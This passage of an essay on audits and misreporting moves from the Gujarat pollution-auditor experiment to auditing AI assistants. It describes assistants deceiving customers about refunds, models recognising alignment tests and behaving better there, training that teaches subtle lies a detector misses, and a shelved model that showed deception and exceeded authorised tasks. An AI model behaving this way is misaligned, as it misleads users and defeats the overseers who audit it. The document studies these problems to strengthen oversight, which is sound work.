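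### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There seems to be no randomised test of whether audits make stock analysts more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a test on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a company hires the accountants who check its books. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent the results to the regulator.

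The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely looked closely at the reports because it did not trust them. Plants had good reason to want a clean report, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants in the study. An auditor known for leniency could expect more work.

Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors did not take the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who invents a reading may not know how much the plant pollutes, but this is still informed misreporting, because the auditor knows the reading was not measured.

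The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the ordinary system. For the rest, which Duflo and colleagues chose at random, they made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
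- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

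Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both systems.

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful component of smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported most of the readings as just below the limit, at 75–100% of the permitted level.

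| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The reform eliminated about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the reformed plants, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest auditors joining the reformed system.

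About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. A few extremely high readings at ordinary plants also affect the average. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

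### Which parts of the reform mattered?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the new pay made auditors more honest, as long as nothing else changed at those plants at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at the ordinary plants, though not at the reformed ones, perhaps because they realised that ordinary plants could be checked too.

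Higher pay alone probably does not explain the results. Auditors who worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet their reports differed between the two systems. Higher pay may still have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator disqualified them.

The parts also seem to depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even if a central fund pays the bill. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a clean report.

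The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the least accurate, but checks were frequent. If the colleges had an independent 20% chance of checking each set of readings, they would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten sets from the same auditor. Small rewards may have been enough partly because the reform had also removed most of what an auditor could gain by lying.

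The settlement's monitoring had little in common with this system. Banks hired the monitors and knew roughly when to expect the review, and the monitors asked about the banks' procedures. To resemble the Gujarat reform, the settlement would have had to require outside inspectors to check a random sample of ratings throughout the year.

### How far the result carries over to opinions

Those inspectors would have struggled to know what to measure, because nobcan check whether a stock is worth buying the way an engineer can take a second reading at a chimney. Another analyst can rate the same stock, but two honest analysts often disagree. If a bank paid its analysts more for agreeing with the second opinion, they would learn to predict that opinion, whatever they believed themselves.

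Auditors could compare ratings with later share prices, but luck strongly affects how a single rating turns out, so a bad result does not show that the analyst was insincere. Pollution readings also vary from day to day, but Duflo and colleagues could average out much of that variation because they had many readings of the same pollutants taken close together. An analyst may publish only a few ratings a year, each on a different company.

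The method would work better for factual statements in a research report, such as how much cash a company has or whether it has lost a major customer. An inspector could check a random sample of these against the company's records. Earnings forecasts fall in between, because the company soon reports the true figure but an honest forecast can still be wrong.

For the ratings, the nearest equivalent would be to pick a random sample and read what the analyst had written privately about each company. This would test sincerity directly, and analysts would not know in advance which ratings inspectors would choose. But they would know that someone might read their messages, and could share their real opinions only by phone. The plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity, because they knew when their auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. The colleges' unannounced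 visits made that harder, but a surprise check of an analyst's messages would still miss any opinion the analyst never wrote down.

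## Can AI assistants be audited in a way that deters misreporting?

At the end of 2026, the auditors with the best access to AI companies looked mainly for catastrophic risks, and few checked whether assistants mislead their users. The companies also chose their own auditors and could withhold some evidence. Even a good audit deters misreporting only if a bad result has bad consequences for whoever can change the assistant's behaviour.

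### Who audits AI companies, and on what terms

Outsiders used to test most models shortly before release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about the company's own monitoring. Apollo stood to gain from the argument, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator.

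Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started doing this with METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

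OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each has its own terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
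| Who pays | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace, and holds that evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| What the auditor may see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | For six weeks, a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company may hold back | Certain sensitive findings | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

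Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body above the company's managers will see everything Transluce finds.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

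OpenAI can also ask outside assessors to delay publication so that it has time to fix problems first, under the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible when a finding could help an attacker. But the public may then learn of a problem only after the company has fixed it, which makes the disclosure less embarrassing and may weaken the company's incentive to prevent such problems.

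Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The Slack restriction is serious because it stops assessors from comparing the company's public statements with its staff's private ones, as investigators did at Merrill Lynch.

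In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest after plants lost the power to choose and pay them. AI companies still choose their auditors. Refusing a fee, as Transluce does, removes one reason to be lenient, but wanting further access can be another. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer.

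### What the evaluators have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that the company's models as of July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR had its new access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but redacted nothing.

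Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models were not capable enough to do such harm than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone who read only that version could not have discovered.

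An earlier review found a more ordinary mistake. In February, Anthropic had argued, partly from an internal survey about how people used its models, that the risk of the models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. The miscount may well have been an honest error. An auditor who has the underlying answers can correct such a figure without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead.

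When auditors get more access, readers may also see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

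Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing that disagreement, which is some evidence of METR's independence. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also has no power to fine Anthropic or block a model, so the main consequence of a bad review is bad publicity. Bad publicity can matter a great deal to a company whose customers and regulators follow these reviews, but nobody has measured how much it changes companies' behavior.

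### Catastrophic risk and commercial honesty

Anthropic's report covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A chatbot that talks travellers out of valid refunds falls outside all three, and passing an audit for one kind of harm may be weak evidence about the other. Apollo, for instance, is examining whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. An assistant that invents a refund rule because its operator wants fewer refunds deceives the customer, but it may be following its instructions, so it could pass every test for subverting its developers.

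Transluce's pilot is more relevant to honesty towards users. It will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If any of those tests put an assistant under pressure to save a company money, Transluce could find out whether they work well. But the pilot will not show what a particular airline's or shop's assistant tells customers.

To establish whether any company has told its assistant to lie, an auditor would need the operator's instructions, the policy that applies, the customer's record and a sample of real conversations. The embedded evaluators work inside developers, but most of this material belongs to operators. An auditor who saw only the model could establish only that it will lie when told to.

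### An audit of shopping advice

Researchers can still study consumer AI products from the outside. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited the shopping advice of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 short questions that people had typed to chatbots about physical products and asked each one three times on each service's public website, using internet connections in the Netherlands. They also sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the developer interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the models directly.

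The table covers the websites. Its first two rows count only answers that recommended a product or brand.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in recommended products when asked again | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Overlap in websites shown as sources when asked again | 26% | 30% | 46% |

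Overlap is the number of items that appear in both answers, divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If one answer recommends phones A, B and C and the next recommends C, D and E, they share one phone out of five, an overlap of 20%. The true overlap is somewhat higher than the table shows, because "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" were counted as different products.

ChatGPT's advice thus sounded the most personal and was the least consistent. When an analyst says "my pick", investors can reasonably assume the pick will be the same an hour later. But ChatGPT's list of products often changed within a few hours, so one answer is poor evidence of what it usually recommends.

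Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini often cited different sources through the API than on their websites. This is their most useful result for auditors, because much earlier research on AI shopping advice relied on the API, which is easier to control. They sent each question to the API within a fraction of a second of capturing the website's answer. The source websites overlapped by only 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini, and 61% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43% of the Gemini pairs had no source website in common. The study did not test whether the advice was false, whether the models had information that contradicted it or whether advertising influenced them.

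Some of that is normal variation, since the public versions also changed their sources from one attempt to the next. But the sources from repeated attempts on ChatGPT's public version overlapped by 26%, more than twice their overlap with the API's sources. Manufacturers' sites also appeared more often through ChatGPT's API, and technology publications more often on its website. An auditor who used only the API might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT was sending shoppers to manufacturers.

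The comparison covered only the sources, not the recommended products, so it does not show that people using the website would have received different advice. ChatGPT's website also did not identify the model that was answering, and the API may have used a different one. Still, an auditor who wants to know what users see should test the product they use, such as the chatbot on an airline's website with the airline's instructions in place.

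European law may make such audits more common. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. OpenAI must therefore address risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These audits could test commercial honesty, but auditors could instead check only that OpenAI has suitable procedures, as the monitors did at the settlement banks.

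### When the model recognises the test

An inspection reveals less when the people being inspected recognise it. Restaurant staff who know the health inspector's face can take special care with that one meal. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

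That figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The model might mention the possibility of a test just as often with real users, so the figure does not show that it could tell tests from real work. The cases were alignment tests, which can contain conspicuous temptations, and a routine dispute about a parcel might arouse less suspicion. In the remaining 4% of cases, the model may have recognised the test without writing that down.

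An invented example shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose an assistant makes false claims in 20% of conversations when it suspects nothing, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = 1.8%.

The rate for real customers depends on how often the assistant suspects them of being testers:

| Real conversations in which it suspects a test | False claims to real customers | False claims in the audit |
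|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 96% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

In the last row, the suspicion does no harm to the audit and protects customers. Similarly, drivers who think any grey car might be the police have a reason to obey the speed limit everywhere. An assistant that can tell tests from real work is a problem for the auditor. Its chance of detection, which is part of the earlier condition for when misreporting pays, is high in tests and low at work.

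There is evidence that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight can affect their behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI on this effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Auditors can make their tests more realistic, but models also keep getting better at spotting small inconsistencies. A more robust approach is to examine a random sample of past conversations with real customers, which is the closest equivalent to the unannounced visits in Gujarat. If the auditor picks the sample afterwards, nothing in a conversation can reveal that it will be audited.

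The sample need not be large. If an assistant makes false claims in 5% of disputes over valid refunds, an auditor who examines 200 of them should find about ten false claims, and would have less than one chance in 10,000 of finding none. If the rate is 1%, the auditor would find none about 13% of the time. A larger sample would reduce that chance, and an assistant that handles thousands of disputes a week can supply one. The auditor would still need the operator's cooperation, a way to protect customers' privacy, and a neutral question to establish whether the model knew what the customer was owed.

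### Retraining the model

Barring an analyst can deter other analysts, but withdrawing a model does not change how other models behave. Retraining changes a model's behaviour more directly, by making penalised answers less likely.

Training may remove only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose an answer that avoids a refund earns an assistant 10 points in training and an honest answer earns 4. The assistant can lie crudely, by citing a rule that isn't in the written policy, or subtly, by exaggerating the trouble of a card refund. The developer's detector catches 90% of the crude lies and 10% of the subtle ones, and it never flags an honest answer.

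| Answer | Average score with a 20-point penalty | Average score with a 70-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 4 |
| Subtle lie | 8 | 3 |
| Crude lie | −8 | −53 |

With the smaller penalty, training favours subtle lies. The developer would see detected lies fall sharply and might conclude that the assistant had become honest. Honesty scores best only if the penalty exceeds 60 points.

A large penalty does not solve the problem if the detector often makes mistakes. If it flagged 10% of honest answers and 10% of subtle lies, the penalty would lower both scores equally, and the lies would still score higher. Harsher training would then only make the assistant avoid whatever the detector reacts to. Something similar happened to the reasoning in Google's accidental training run.

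Developers can reduce this risk by checking answers against the facts. When a written policy determines what a customer is owed in a refund dispute, a grader with that information can penalise any answer that leaves the customer with a false impression, however the assistant creates it. Training on good examples can also help, as it did modestly for the small model in KnownLieBench. Developers can also keep one test out of training. If lies fall from 20% to 1% according to the detector used in training, but only to 12% on the separate test, the assistant has probably learned to lie in ways the detector misses.

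That safeguard weakens if the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes. Suppose a model that still misleads customers has a 40% chance of passing by luck, and retraining changes neither its behavior nor that chance. After three attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. An outside auditor should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one on sale passed.

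### Stopping a release

A developer has more to lose than its model does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

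This shows that a company will sometimes give up a release over deception, even under heavy competition. OpenAI bore the cost, since it had trained the model and could not sell it. A company that expects such losses has a reason to deal with deception early in training, when it is cheaper to fix. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

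OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case is weak evidence about outside audits. Its embedded assessors had not yet started, and a company with lower standards might have released the same model. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but that does not show whether the developers had made the model more honest or only better at passing the tests.

Blocking a release is also a blunt response to commercial misreporting. A model may be honest with nearly everyone and mislead customers only when an operator presses it to. Withdrawing the model would punish honest operators too, so a developer is more likely to cut off the operator responsible. To do that, the developer has to monitor the model in use and find out which operators are pressing it to mislead customers.

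### Fining the company

Operators usually keep the money that a misleading answer saves, and they can be fined. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that consumer authorities in the United States and the European Union already act against deceptive advertising. An assistant's false statement about a refund raises similar concerns.

Suppose an assistant handles 50,000 valid refund requests a year, worth $100 each, and talks 10% of those customers out of their refunds. The operator gains $500,000. If regulators rely on complaints and have a 2% chance of discovering the practice, the fine has to exceed $25 million to make the practice unprofitable. If they instead audit one operator in five each year and examine 200 random disputes at each, they will almost certainly discover the practice at any audited operator that uses it. The chance of detection is then about 20%, and a fine of just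 over $2.5 million is enough.

An assistant is easier to deter in this respect than an analyst was, because a small sample can show how the assistant behaved over a whole year. The operator can also respond within minutes by deleting the instruction or switching to one of the models that almost never made false claims in KnownLieBench.

Operators could also evade penalties on the wording of their instructions by making it vaguer. A company could replace "avoid refunds by any means available" with "protect our margins" and leave the model to infer that it should avoid refunds, much as bankers could press analysts without dictating a rating. Penalties based on what assistants tell customers would be harder to evade and would give operators a reason to test their assistants before deploying them.

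Fining developers would have a wider effect, because one developer's model may serve thousands of operators. It would give developers a reason to train models that refuse to mislead customers even when instructed to. But a developer cannot know every shop's refund policy, and if it were fined for every false statement, it might train its models to avoid definite answers. Replies such as "please check the policy" would not be lies, but they would give customers little help.

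Finally, the law may punish an operator more severely if it knew that its assistant was misleading people. Such a rule is fair, but it can give operators a reason not to look, because one that never examines its assistant's conversations has no internal report for investigators to find. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring operators to check a random sample of real disputes and keep the results, just as US brokerages must keep their business messages.
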